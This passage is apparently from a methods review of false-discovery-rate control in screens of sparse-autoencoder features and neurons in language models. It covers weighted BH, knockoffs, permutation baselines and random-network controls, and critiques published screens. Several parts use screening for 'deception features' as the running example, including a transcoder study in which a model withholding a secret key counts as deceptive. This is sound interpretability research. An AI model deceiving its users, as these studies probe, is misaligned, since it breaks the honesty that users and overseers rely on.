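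Weights made less difference in Lin and Lee's real data on type 1 diabetes, which had 459,075 variants and about 4,900 people. Ordinary BH found signals at 12 genes. When Lin and Lee gave ten times the weight to the 1.5 per cent of variants near genes reported in earlier studies, they found signals at 13. The other variants kept a weight of 0.88, so a wrong guess about which variants to favour would have lost few signals.

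Like a feature screen, these studies have labelled groups and very few real effects. But each person is a separate observation, unlike templated prompts, and correlations between genetic variants are mostly local, unlike those between features.

Roeder and Wasserman tried different weights on their synthetic genome with 20 real links. They favoured between 1 and 20 per cent of the tests and gave them up to 50 times the weight of the rest. The search found between two and six of the links, and five across a broad range of settings, with no false discoveries. A researcher therefore does not need precise weights, as long as the favoured tests include real links.

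Weights calculated from estimated effects are less stable, but the loss of power may still be small. In one of Roeder and Wasserman's examples, 100 of 1,000 tests have real effects with an expected score of 9.8, and the best weight for each is 10. If the researcher mistakes 100 of the null tests for effects with an expected score of 0.03, the formula moves almost all the weight to them, and the real effects get weights of 0.01. The real effects would still pass nearly every time, because a score of about 4.9 is enough even with that weight. In Roeder and Wasserman's worst-case calculations, badly estimated weights also usually gave power close to or above that of an unweighted search, except for large effects, which both searches detected easily.

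### When real links are rare

A covariate helps less if even its most promising group is mostly null. Hasan and Schliekelman (2017), in *Optimal Covariate Weighting Increases Discoveries in High-throughput Biology*, simulated 40,000 tests and sorted them into ten equal groups by a covariate. When at least 90 per cent of tests were null and the average real effect was below one standard error, fewer than a quarter of the tests in the top group had real effects. IHW never gave that group an average weight above about eight, where the maximum possible with ten equal groups is ten.

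Hasan and Schliekelman instead give each test its own weight based on its rank by the covariate, so the highest-ranked tests can have weights above 50. When power was very low, this method detected up to ten times as many real effects as IHW. In their example of 5,000 weak effects, raising the average power from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises the expected number of discoveries from 5 to 50. In a real data set of 16,183 genes, rank weights produced over 50 per cent more discoveries than BH, compared with about 10 per cent more for IHW. In a smaller data set of 2,666 proteins, both methods produced about 10 per cent more than BH.

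The simulated covariate was a second, independent measurement of each effect, as precise as the test itself, which is much better than anything a feature screen is likely to have. A pilot study on new prompts could provide such a measurement, but would need as many prompts as the main study to be equally precise. Layer cannot rank features within the same layer, and label-blind magnitude does not measure a link to the behaviour. In further simulations, adding noise to the relationship between the covariate and the effect reduced the advantage of rank weights and eventually reversed it. The method also estimates typical effect sizes from the data being tested, so the proof for weights fixed in advance does not cover it.

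### Covariates that resemble firing rate and magnitude

Some of the covariates that Korthauer and colleagues used in real data have close equivalents for SAE features.

| Covariate in genomics | Equivalent for a feature |
|---|---|
| Share of samples in which a gene or microbe appears | Share of prompts on which the feature fires |
| Average level in the samples where it appears | Average activation on the prompts where the feature fires |
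| Average level over all samples | Average activation over all prompts |

All three were informative in at least one type of data. For microbes, the share of samples in which a microbe appeared seemed more useful than its average level in those samples. Microbe data and feature activations both contain many zeros, so a feature's firing rate may likewise be a better covariate than the size of its activations.

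Korthauer and colleagues also checked whether each covariate was independent of the null p-values. They drew separate histograms of the p-values for low, medium and high values of the covariate. In each, they looked for a flat distribution among the moderate and large p-values, most of which should be null. This check would not catch the errors that t-tests make on sparse features, because those errors can appear only among the very small p-values.

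The check found a problem with one covariate, the number of genes in a set. The problem arose with a test for whether a set contained unusually many genes that differed between two conditions. A single such gene makes up a larger share of a small set, so small sets had too many small p-values. The covariate passed the check with a different test, which used the ranks of all the genes. Whether a covariate is safe therefore depends on the test, as it does for activation magnitude.

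Selecting candidates before testing can also distort learned weights. *Chicdiff*, a program that compares physical contacts between chromosome regions, tests contacts that an earlier step found significant. The null p-values of these contacts are often not uniform, so the program learns its distance weights from randomly chosen pairs of regions. A feature screen has the same problem if the researcher first keeps the features that are most active on deceptive prompts. Learning weights from random features would prevent the selection from distorting the weights, but it would not correct the p-values of the kept features.

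### Methods that also use the direction of an effect

Newer methods model the test scores more closely than IHW does. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (Lin and Tokdar, 2026) proposes a method that uses a hypothesis's score and covariate together to estimate the probability that it is null. The paper compares this method with BH, IHW and five others in simulations with 1,000 tests, 30 repetitions and a target false discovery rate of q = 0.1. The new method found the most real effects, though the false discovery rate of one version slightly exceeded the target in some simulations.

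Part of the advantage came from the direction of the effects. In two simulations, real effects were mostly negative at low values of the covariate and mostly positive at high values. IHW could not use this pattern because two-sided p-values do not include the sign of a score. A researcher who wants only features that fire more on deceptive prompts can keep the sign by using one-sided tests. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit for a feature screen, because about 45 per cent of the null hypotheses in the first simulation were false, and 1,000 tests are too few for IHW to show much advantage over BH.

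Lin and Tokdar also tested 7,004 pairs of brain cells to find those that fire together, with the distance between cells as one of two covariates. They estimated that null scores were centred near 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.74, instead of the usual 0 and 1. Either correlated tests or many weak effects could cause this. Their method selected 1,112 pairs and an older covariate method selected 721, but nobody knows how many of the extra pairs are real.

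*FDR Control via Neural Networks under Covariate-Dependent Symmetric Nulls* (2025) estimates a separate null distribution for each value of the covariate, whereas IHW and AdaPT use p-values as given. This could help if t-tests are less accurate in some layers than in others, but a permutation test is a simpler solution.

### False discoveries in correlated data

In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) measured how often correlated data produce long lists of false discoveries. They used about 610,000 data sets in which every null hypothesis was true. Some were simulations with correlations like those in real biological data, and others were real data with shuffled labels. In most settings, BH at q = 0.05 made no discoveries in over 95 per cent of the data sets, as its guarantee requires.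 In the remaining data sets, it sometimes selected up to 20 per cent of features. In data on about 65 chemicals in urine, where correlations were stronger, it sometimes selected 85 per cent.

These extreme results were rare. In one set of 10,000 simulated data sets, there were about 60 in which more than 5 per cent of the features were false discoveries. Neither more samples nor a different statistical test removed the problem. A long list of features therefore does not prove that any of them are real.

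Kanduri and colleagues then added real effects to 1 or 2 per cent of features in about 160 data sets, deliberately including those 60 or so bad cases. BH found the most real effects but often had many false discoveries. Bonferroni had few false discoveries but missed the most real effects. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure fell between the two, and Kanduri and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. However, it generally had the lowest power of all the methods compared in the simulations of *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025). Good weights can recover some of the lost power, as they did for Ignatiadis and Huber.

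Kanduri and colleagues did not test weighted BH, but weights can make such lists more likely, as in the earlier example of near-copies in a favoured layer. They suggest checking whether the selected features are strongly correlated, as the false discoveries in their gene data were. That check is less useful for SAE features, because features with real links to deception would also be correlated, since they would fire on the same deceptive prompts. They also suggest repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, which suits a feature screen better.

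## Published screens of neurons and features in language models

Most published screens of language models rank features by a score and keep the top few, without a statistical test. Some use a Bonferroni or Holm correction, a few use Benjamini-Hochberg (BH), and others replace separate p-values with methods that allow for correlated features. No published screen appears to weight features by layer, position or activation magnitude, although many use this information to drop features.

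### Rankings without a test

The simplest rule is to take the features whose activation differs most between two sets of prompts. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) keeps the three features with the largest absolute difference for each language. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranks 32,768 features for refusal in three ways. Two rankings are based on how well a feature matches a refusal direction found earlier, and the third on the standardised difference in mean activation between refusals and wrong answers. The study treats features that rank high in all three as the most interpretable.

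*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for features linked to slang by comparing how often each feature fires on slang and on literal uses of words. It then looks for features that are in the top 100 for all three of its languages, which acts as a replication test. The dictionary has more than 100,000 features, so three unrelated lists of 100 would almost never share even one. The lists for one layer share at least ten, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the overlap, although a quirk common to all three data sets could.

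*Language Arithmetics* (2025) scores each neuron by how evenly it fires across languages and selects the 1 to 5 per cent that fire least evenly. This rule would select just as many neurons in a model with no language-specific neurons.

The evidence for a top-ranked feature can also be very weak. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 statements, labelled coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, to Gemma 3 4B and picked two of 16,384 features for each label. One of the two for paradox fired on only three of the 32 paradoxes (9 per cent) and on no other statements. A feature unrelated to the labels that fires on three of the 85 statements has a 5 per cent chance of firing only on paradoxes, so among 100 such features about five would look equally selective. Lee calls the features candidates and warns that some of the others mostly follow the overall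 size of the residual stream.

Lee ran no such test on the search over 16,384 features, but was much stricter when testing, in the same study, whether a classifier could tell coherent statements from the rest at 35 depths. There, Lee shuffled labels only within families of related statements, which suits templated prompts, and applied a Bonferroni correction for the 35 tests.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selects features by steering them. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. The study asked a model about a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. It then raised or lowered one feature by five times its activation, and stored the feature if the answer flipped. Repeating this over many prompts gave 112 "deception features". However, a feature that is tested more often has more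 chances to flip an answer, so this number means little unless we know how often steering an unrelated feature also flips one.

### Corrections that rarely decide the list

Some screens correct for multiple tests but also require a minimum effect size, which is much harder to meet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 others. A feature must have a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01 in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations. It must also have an AUC of at least 0.6, meaning that a random reasoning text activates it more than a random other text at least 60 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half. With this many texts, an AUC of 0.6 implies an uncorrected p-value of about 1 in 100 trillion, so every feature that meets the AUC requirement would also meet the p-value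 requirement, even in a dictionary of a million features.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, screened the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 Medium for links to literary style, using 156 chunks of Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and 153 chunks of an imitation by GPT-4. Enkhbayar ran a Welch test on each neuron with a Bonferroni threshold of about 1 in 100 million, then ranked the neurons by Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) and kept the top 500. With samples of this size, a neuron passes the threshold if its d is above about 0.67. Enkhbayar's tables list 853 neurons with a d above 1, so the correction did not affect the top 500.

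The numbers in this study are hard to rely on. Its headline count, 27,122 significant neurons out of 32,768 in the last eight layers, uses p < 0.05 instead of the Bonferroni threshold. The largest d is 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in the tables. The chunks are not independent, since all the literary ones come from one story. Each chunk is 512 tokens long and supposedly overlaps the next by 128, but a 14,000-word story would give only about 50 such chunks. The count of 156 would make more sense if each chunk started about 128 tokens after the last, so that neighbours shared three quarters of their text.

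Enkhbayar also removed some of the selected neurons while the model was writing, and measured the effect with a style score that combined only short words, sentence length and comma use. Removing one neuron from layer 21 lowered the score by 13 per cent, and removing five lowered it by 8 per cent. But removing 10, 20 or 50 raised it by 11, 14 and 26 per cent respectively. Enkhbayar concluded that neurons which respond to literary text may interfere with writing it. The results could also be due to chance, because Enkhbayar scored short samples of text and did not test the effect of removing random neurons.

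Moghadasi and Ghaderi show that even with a strict correction, results can depend on a quirk of the prompts. When they left out the 45 prompts containing "the keys", only five features passed the Holm correction, compared with 146 in the full set. Part of the drop is due to lower statistical power, as only 19 failures remained. They also ran the screen on five randomly generated sets of prompts, and the top-ranked feature in the original set did not rank first in any of the other four.

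Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 linked to whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. In each layer, they kept the neurons that most often strongly influenced the model's prediction for at least one word class. This left 6,623 of 458,752 neurons, of which 5,228 had a p-value below 0.05 in a chi-squared test, without correction for multiple testing.

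The missing correction would hardly matter if those p-values were valid. At most about 331 null neurons would be expected to have p-values below 0.05, or 6 per cent of the list, so BH with q = 0.07 would have selected at least as many neurons. The more serious problem is that Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose the 6,623 neurons using the same word classes and sentences as the test, so neurons that favoured one class by chance were more likely to be included. Removing the selected neurons changed the class of the predicted word 41 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random neurons, so many of them clearly affect the output. But Norouzi and colleagues had first chosen them for their influence on predictions, so random neurons are a weak baseline.

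*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a correction that takes little computation and allows for correlated features. The correction shuffles the labels 200 times and records the largest difference in mean activation across all features in each shuffle. These maximums averaged 1.43, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 3.34. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. The same shuffles could test every feature, since any feature with a real difference above about 3.3 would pass at the 5 per cent family-wise level.

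This method needs only 200 shuffles because each maximum is taken over the whole dictionary, whereas computing separate p-values would take hundreds of thousands. It limits the family-wise error rate, so it will usually find fewer features than BH. Raw differences also favour features with large activations. Dividing by the standard deviation does not easily fix this, because standardised scores in this study could be larger under shuffled labels than under the real ones.

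### Screens that use BH

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, estimated two kinds of difficulty for each of 1,040 planning problems. They then tested whether the activation of each of 5,120 neurons in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B was correlated with either kind. BH at q = 0.05 selected 4,960 neurons, or 97 per cent of the layer.

A list this long is not very informative. When nearly everything passes, the BH cutoff is close to 0.05, and with 1,040 problems a correlation of 0.06 meets it. The problems also come from only eight tasks, and the 130 problems in each task share much of their difficulty score. A neuron that responds to the wording of one task will therefore be correlated with difficulty. The effective sample size for this purpose is closer to eight than to 1,040.

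Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up analysis, which predicted difficulty on a task left out of the training data. Each time, they chose the 50 most selective neurons again without using that task. These neurons predicted difficulty less accurately than the whole layer did. Their mean squared error was 1.53 on the first kind of difficulty, compared with 1.25 for the whole layer, and 4.75 on the second, compared with 4.18.

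*VFUSE* (2026) is closer to the screen discussed here, but it studies a protein model rather than a language model. It tests 12,288 SAE features for links to virulence and applies BH at q = 0.05. Related proteins cause the same difficulty as templated prompts. The best classifier built on the features had an AUC of 0.88 when the study split the proteins at random, and 0.82 when it kept similar proteins in the same split. For language models, Guo and colleagues apply BH within each task before intervening on features.

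### Allowing a few false hits

Carlson wanted a correction that works however the features are correlated. The method limits the probability of k or more false hits, so k = 1 gives the ordinary family-wise error rate. It records whether each feature fires in each text, computes a t-statistic for every feature, and finds the cutoff as follows:

1. Subtract each feature's average, so that no feature has an effect.
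2. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each text, multiply all of that text's values by it, and recompute every statistic.
3. Record the k-th largest statistic, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff.

Each random number multiplies all of a text's values, so features that fire together stay correlated. Fewer than k null features should exceed the cutoff in about 95 per cent of studies.

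Carlson first applied the method to an experiment on political dissent. The 1,033 participants saw one of two versions of a tweet, which differed in whether its writer had read an article before joining a campaign about police funding. They then explained why they thought the writer had joined. Two features passed with k = 1, and 11 passed with k = 5.

The gain came from allowing more false hits, not from the treatment of correlations. The same two features exceed the Bonferroni cutoff for 12,005 tests, a t-statistic of about 4.6. Based on Carlson's published statistics, ordinary BH at q = 0.05 would also select those two, unless dozens of other features fell just short of Carlson's cutoff. At q = 0.10, it would select at least seven. The 11 features also overlap in meaning, since seven of their descriptions mention an article.

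The method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. For p features and n texts, the proof requires k⁸ × log(pn)⁵/n to be close to zero. In this experiment, that quantity is about 1,100 with k = 1 and nearly 400,000 times larger with k = 5. The actual error may still be small, but the proof does not guarantee it. Carlson says k must stay small, so a researcher could not use this proof to allow, say, 20 false hits in a list of 400.

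Carlson's second application used 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by...". Carlson dropped features that fired more often than the median in the SAE's training text, which removed many grammatical features. Carlson also dropped features that never fired in the answers. Of the remaining 3,915 features, 818 passed with k = 5.

The null hypothesis behind these 818 discoveries was that a feature has no chance of firing on an answer. Every remaining feature had fired at least once, which disproves that hypothesis, so no false discovery was possible and the discoveries are not comparable to those of a feature screen. The confidence intervals are more useful, showing for example that a feature for rising prices fires on between 39 and 55 per cent of answers. A screen for deception would need a comparison group, like the one in the first application.

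### How knockoffs work

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes the closest published example of a screen of language-model features designed to control the false discovery rate (FDR). It uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. The copies must be made without using the labels, and swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.

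Enkhbayar trains one classifier on the features and their copies together. If β is the weight the classifier gives a feature and β̃ the weight it gives the copy, the feature's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

A null feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores of −t or lower is therefore an estimate of how many null features have scores of t or higher. The method selects every feature with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

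(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 features have scores of at least 0.2 and three have scores of −0.2 or lower, the estimate is (3 + 1)/40, or 0.10. Because of the added one, the method can never select fewer than ten features when q = 0.10.

This controls the FDR however the features are correlated, provided the copies are correct. Unlike in a BH screen, a feature here is null if it provides no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. If two features are nearly identical and only one adds information, the other is null, whereas a screen that tests features one at a time would treat both as linked to the label.

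### What Enkhbayar found

Enkhbayar looked for features of Pythia-70M, a small research model, linked to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The features came from an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 3. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest mean activation, because constructing knockoff copies requires more sentences than features. At a target false discovery rate of q = 0.1, the knockoff method selected 129 of the 512, using a cutoff of 0.158.

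The filter ignores the labels, so it should not favour false discoveries. But it removes 98 per cent of the dictionary, so the finding that about a quarter of the features carry sentiment applies only to the most active ones. The filter would probably remove a feature for a rare but strongly emotional phrase. The selected features fire on 5 to 74 per cent of sentences. Enkhbayar takes this as an argument against filtering by activation, although the study itself uses such a filter.

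The copies are a more serious problem. Enkhbayar builds them by mixing the original features and adding normally distributed noise, so that their means and correlations match. A feature that fires on 5 per cent of sentences is zero on the rest, while its copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two changes the distribution, so the scores of null features may not be evenly balanced around zero. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, which either many real links or poor copies could explain. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations, because positive and negative scores should be equally common when there are no real links.

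The copies also contain random noise, so another run would give a different list. Enkhbayar reports only one run, so the paper does not show how many of the 129 features would be selected again.

Two other results that Enkhbayar presents as support are weak. The classifier was right on 77.4 per cent of sentences, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but these were the sentences it was trained on. A least-squares classifier trained on 1,024 columns of pure noise, as many as the features and copies combined, would be right on about 72 per cent of 4,096 training sentences. The penalty that Enkhbayar used would lower the accuracy expected from noise, but it would still be well above 50 per cent. Enkhbayar also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected features, but a large gap is inevitable when features are selected by their scores. The top quarter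 of a set of normally distributed random numbers differs from the rest by a d of about 2.7.

Enkhbayar calls the features with the most negative scores "actively misleading" because their copies were more useful to the classifier, but this misreads the method. About half of all null features should have negative scores, and the selection rule relies on this to estimate the number of false discoveries. A negative score means only that the copy received more weight than the feature in this run, and a new set of copies could reverse it. Even a feature with a real link can have a negative score if the classifier uses a nearly identical feature from the dictionary instead.

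### Selection by sparse classifiers

Some screens train a classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero and select the rest. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) does this to find neurons linked to invented citations. It repeats the training on 20 random halves of the data and keeps neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of them, a method called stability selection. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false discoveries is then at most

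5s²/p

where s is the average number of neurons selected per round and p is the number of candidates. With a million neurons, this is 0.45 if each round selects 300 neurons, but 5 if each round selects 1,000. The study reports a bound well below one. One of the assumptions is that all null neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful if some of them are strongly correlated with linked neurons. A prompt quirk present throughout the data would also survive the repeated halving.

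A classifier can work well without identifying unusual features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses a sparse classifier to find features linked to hallucination, and compared the chosen features with random ones. The average AUC was 0.775 for the chosen features and 0.761 for the random ones. The typical chosen feature had an activation frequency of 58 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the random features. The classifier had in effect favoured common features, although it had not been told to use activation frequency.

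### Layer and activation as filters

Several of these screens already use covariates that could set weights, but only to decide which features to keep. The table shows whether each filter uses the same labels as the test or ranking.

| Screen | Information used | What the filter keeps | Uses the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar (sentiment) | Mean activation over all sentences | 512 most active features | No |
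| Carlson (inflation) | Firing rate in the SAE's training text | Less common half | No |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Layer | Layer 8 | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Layer | Layer that best predicts difficulty | Yes |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Influence on predictions, by word class | Most frequent neurons in any class | Yes |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Activation strength, by language | Neurons that are strong in any language | Yes |
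| *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script* | Firing rate, by language | Features that are common in any language | Yes |

The last filter, from *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), requires a feature to fire on at least 98 per cent of examples and 10 per cent of tokens in at least one language. The filters in the last three rows have the fault that Bourgon and colleagues found in genetic filters applied to each group separately. This fault would invalidate any BH correction added afterwards, but it does not invalidate the two language studies' rankings, because they report no p-values.

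Researchers have started to discuss multiple testing in screens of language-model components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that confidence intervals are too optimistic when someone scans many components and reports the best, and suggests Bonferroni or a form of FDR control. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the tools statisticians could develop. Covariate methods such as IHW so far appear only in the general statistics literature, where *FDR Control via Neural Networks under Covariate-Dependent Symmetric Nulls* reviews several of them.

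The label-blind filters in the table would be easy to turn into weights. Enkhbayar's filter is equivalent to a weight of 64 for the 512 most active features and zero for the other 32,256. A researcher using permutation tests and weighted BH could instead give each of the active features ten times the weight of each of the others, or about 8.8 and 0.88. The other features would then stay in the search and need only slightly stronger evidence than without weights.

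## Control experiments: random networks, inserted words and overlapping features

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) does not show why a selected feature is linked to the behaviour. The feature may only respond to a word, as the feature for "keys" did in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen. Researchers have studied this problem by running the usual analyses in settings where the interesting explanation cannot be true, such as an untrained network.

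### Screening a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, an early Google language model, with all its parameters set to random values. The study ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over tokens. It then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, were correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some had p-values below 0.05.

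With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for uncorrected significance at the 5% level. The study deliberately applies no correction, and predicts that Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) would remove these weak correlations. In a screen of 16,384 features, a feature that was the only discovery would need a correlation of about 0.27 to pass BH.

BH cannot remove effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Such effects occur because a random network still turns different words into different activations. Reviews containing "awful" will therefore produce different activations from reviews containing "wonderful", and a classifier can use the difference. The hypothesis of no link is false here, so a valid test with enough data should reject it, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

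The study therefore uses a stricter baseline than chance. It trains the same classifier on 100 random versions of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one. If b of them do, the p-value is (b + 1)/101. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

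A third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained model's last layers explained significantly more than the random ones.

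The sentiment result shows that beating chance is a poor standard for judging what a model has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and the test may have been too weak to confirm that advantage.

A researcher could test a feature screen in the same way by training an SAE on each random network and screening its features with the same prompts. This would show whether the screen selects more features, or finds a higher top score, in the trained model than in the random ones. It would not give a p-value for each feature, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another.

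### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on trained and random versions of the Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features fire. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, so that the embeddings no longer identified the words.

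In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, but in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A sensible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and a researcher who keeps only features with sensible descriptions may still keep many that only detect words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, training set only the threshold and the decoder. The encoder weights kept their random starting values, so each feature fired when the activations pointed far enough along a random direction. They then ran a small screen for concepts such as sentiment and profession. For each concept, they chose the feature whose mean activation differed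 most between positive and negative examples and used it alone to predict the concept. With about 225 features active at a time, accuracy was 0.70 for a fully trained SAE, 0.70 for a version with random decoder directions and 0.65 for the random-encoder version, where guessing gives 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues explain that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. These matches depend on which directions happen to be in the dictionary, not on which prompts were sampled. A random direction that happens to correlate with sentiment will still do so on new prompts, so it would pass both BH and a confirmation test.

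In simulations with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features when some were much more common than others. The SAEs still explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This may be a reason to give more weight to features that fire often, but the data were artificial and the simulations did not test links to any behaviour.

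Random directions could also serve as a baseline for individual features. A researcher could generate 1.6 million of them at one layer, set their thresholds so that they fire about as often as real features, and score them on the same prompts. A real feature's p-value would come from its rank among the random features with similar firing rates. This tests whether the feature is more closely associated with the behaviour than a random direction is. It doesn't measure sampling error, because every score comes from the same prompts, so the researcher would still need a permutation test.

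### Inserting words into ordinary text

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* directly tests whether selected features respond to words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data set, it selects the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between 64-token passages of reasoning and of general web text. Their average d was usually between 0.7 and 1.0, which, with 1,000 passages of each kind, is overwhelming evidence of a link.

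The study then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into the web text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active, depending on the combination. Across the 14 combinations in the study's main table, 74 per cent of features responded and 44 per cent responded strongly (a d of at least 0.8).

These figures may be somewhat high, because the study tried several ways of inserting the words, used the one with the largest effect, and counted a d of 0.2 or more as a response. The test also shows only that the words are enough to activate a feature, not whether anything else activates it too.

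The study then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, 248 in total. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature to at least half of its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept its activation below 5 per cent. None of the features met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is weaker evidence than the insertion results, because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and few features of any kind might survive that. The study also notes that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

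A simplified calculation in the study suggests why SAEs favour such phrases. It assumes that the activations during reasoning have two parts. One is a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", with size a along a single direction. The other is the varied content of the reasoning, with typical total size b spread evenly over many directions. Training with a penalty λ on the sum of the activations lowers every activation by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

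With a = b = 1, 100 directions for the content and λ/2 = 0.2, the activation for the cue falls from 1 to 0.8. Activations for the content directions typically have a size of 0.1, so most become zero. The code keeps 64 per cent of the cue's squared size and about 1 per cent of the content's, so a screen would find the cue but miss the reasoning.

### Small overlaps in large samples

A feature can also pass the screen because it overlaps slightly with the feature that matters. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) study this in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, using randomised trials whose outcomes are images or videos. They encode each image with an SAE and test every feature for a difference between the treated and untreated groups.

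Mencattini and colleagues prove that if a share ρ of the m features differ between the groups by at least some fixed amount, however small, the probability of selecting all ρm of them approaches one as the sample grows, even with a Bonferroni correction. The expected score of a feature with effect τ and standard deviation σ is proportional to √n × τ/σ, where n is the sample size. The Bonferroni cutoff grows roughly as √(2 log m) and does not depend on n, so every non-zero effect eventually passes it. The same happens if the sample stays fixed and the treatment's effect grows.

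In one simulation, a treatment changes one outcome, and one feature equals that outcome. Every other feature is random noise plus 0.01 times the outcome. As the sample or the treatment effect grew, the tests selected all the other features too.

How soon this happens depends on the size of the overlap. Suppose there are 16,384 features and the treatment shifts the outcome by one standard deviation. With an overlap of 0.01, Bonferroni would select half of the overlapping features at about 870,000 observations, and BH with q = 0.05 at about 200,000. BH needs fewer because its threshold loosens as the list grows. With an overlap of 0.1, the numbers fall to about 8,700 and 2,000. A screen of 300 prompts is therefore fairly safe from very small overlaps, but one with several thousand could select many features that have little to do with the behaviour.

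Mencattini and colleagues propose a stepwise search:

1. Test every feature and keep those that pass the Bonferroni threshold.
2. From these, select only the feature with the largest effect.
3. Test the remaining features again, comparing treated and untreated cases with similar activations on the features already selected.
4. Repeat until nothing passes.

They prove that, with enough data, this method selects exactly one feature for each real effect. The proof assumes that the SAE nearly separates the effects into different features, which they call their strongest assumption. The proof does not bound the FDR for a given sample size.

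A test of the stepwise search used photographs of faces, with simulated treatments that affected two attributes. As the sample grew, every method found the right features, but uncorrected tests, Bonferroni and FDR control also selected more and more overlapping ones. The stepwise search largely avoided this. Its advantage was smaller in very small samples, because the overlapping features did not pass any of the tests.

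In a real trial with 44 videos of ants, the search selected two of 4,608 features. One fired when ants groomed each other, a behaviour that earlier studies had found the treatment to affect. The other fired on a coloured mark in the background that happened to be more common in one group. That difference was real in this sample, but only someone who knows the experiment can recognise it as irrelevant. The search used no Bonferroni correction. Without one, a search would normally select far more than two features, so the repeated tests may have had little power with so few videos.

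### When few features are exactly null

In a randomised trial, the treatment may have no effect at all on many features. Features are less likely to be completely unrelated to the behaviour when the behaviour is the model's own output. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen, for example, the prompt determines both the feature's activation and whether the model fails. Two quantities that both depend on the prompt will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero over a large population of prompts, because length, topic and vocabulary can each produce a small correlation.

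Psychologists know this problem from surveys. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* cites Paul Meehl's observation that almost everything correlates with everything else in large data sets of human behaviour, so the hypothesis of no association may always be false. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* describes the same problem in medical databases, where tiny effects become significant in very large samples. If a feature's correlation with failure is 0.05, its expected score is about 0.9 for 300 prompts and 5 for 10,000.

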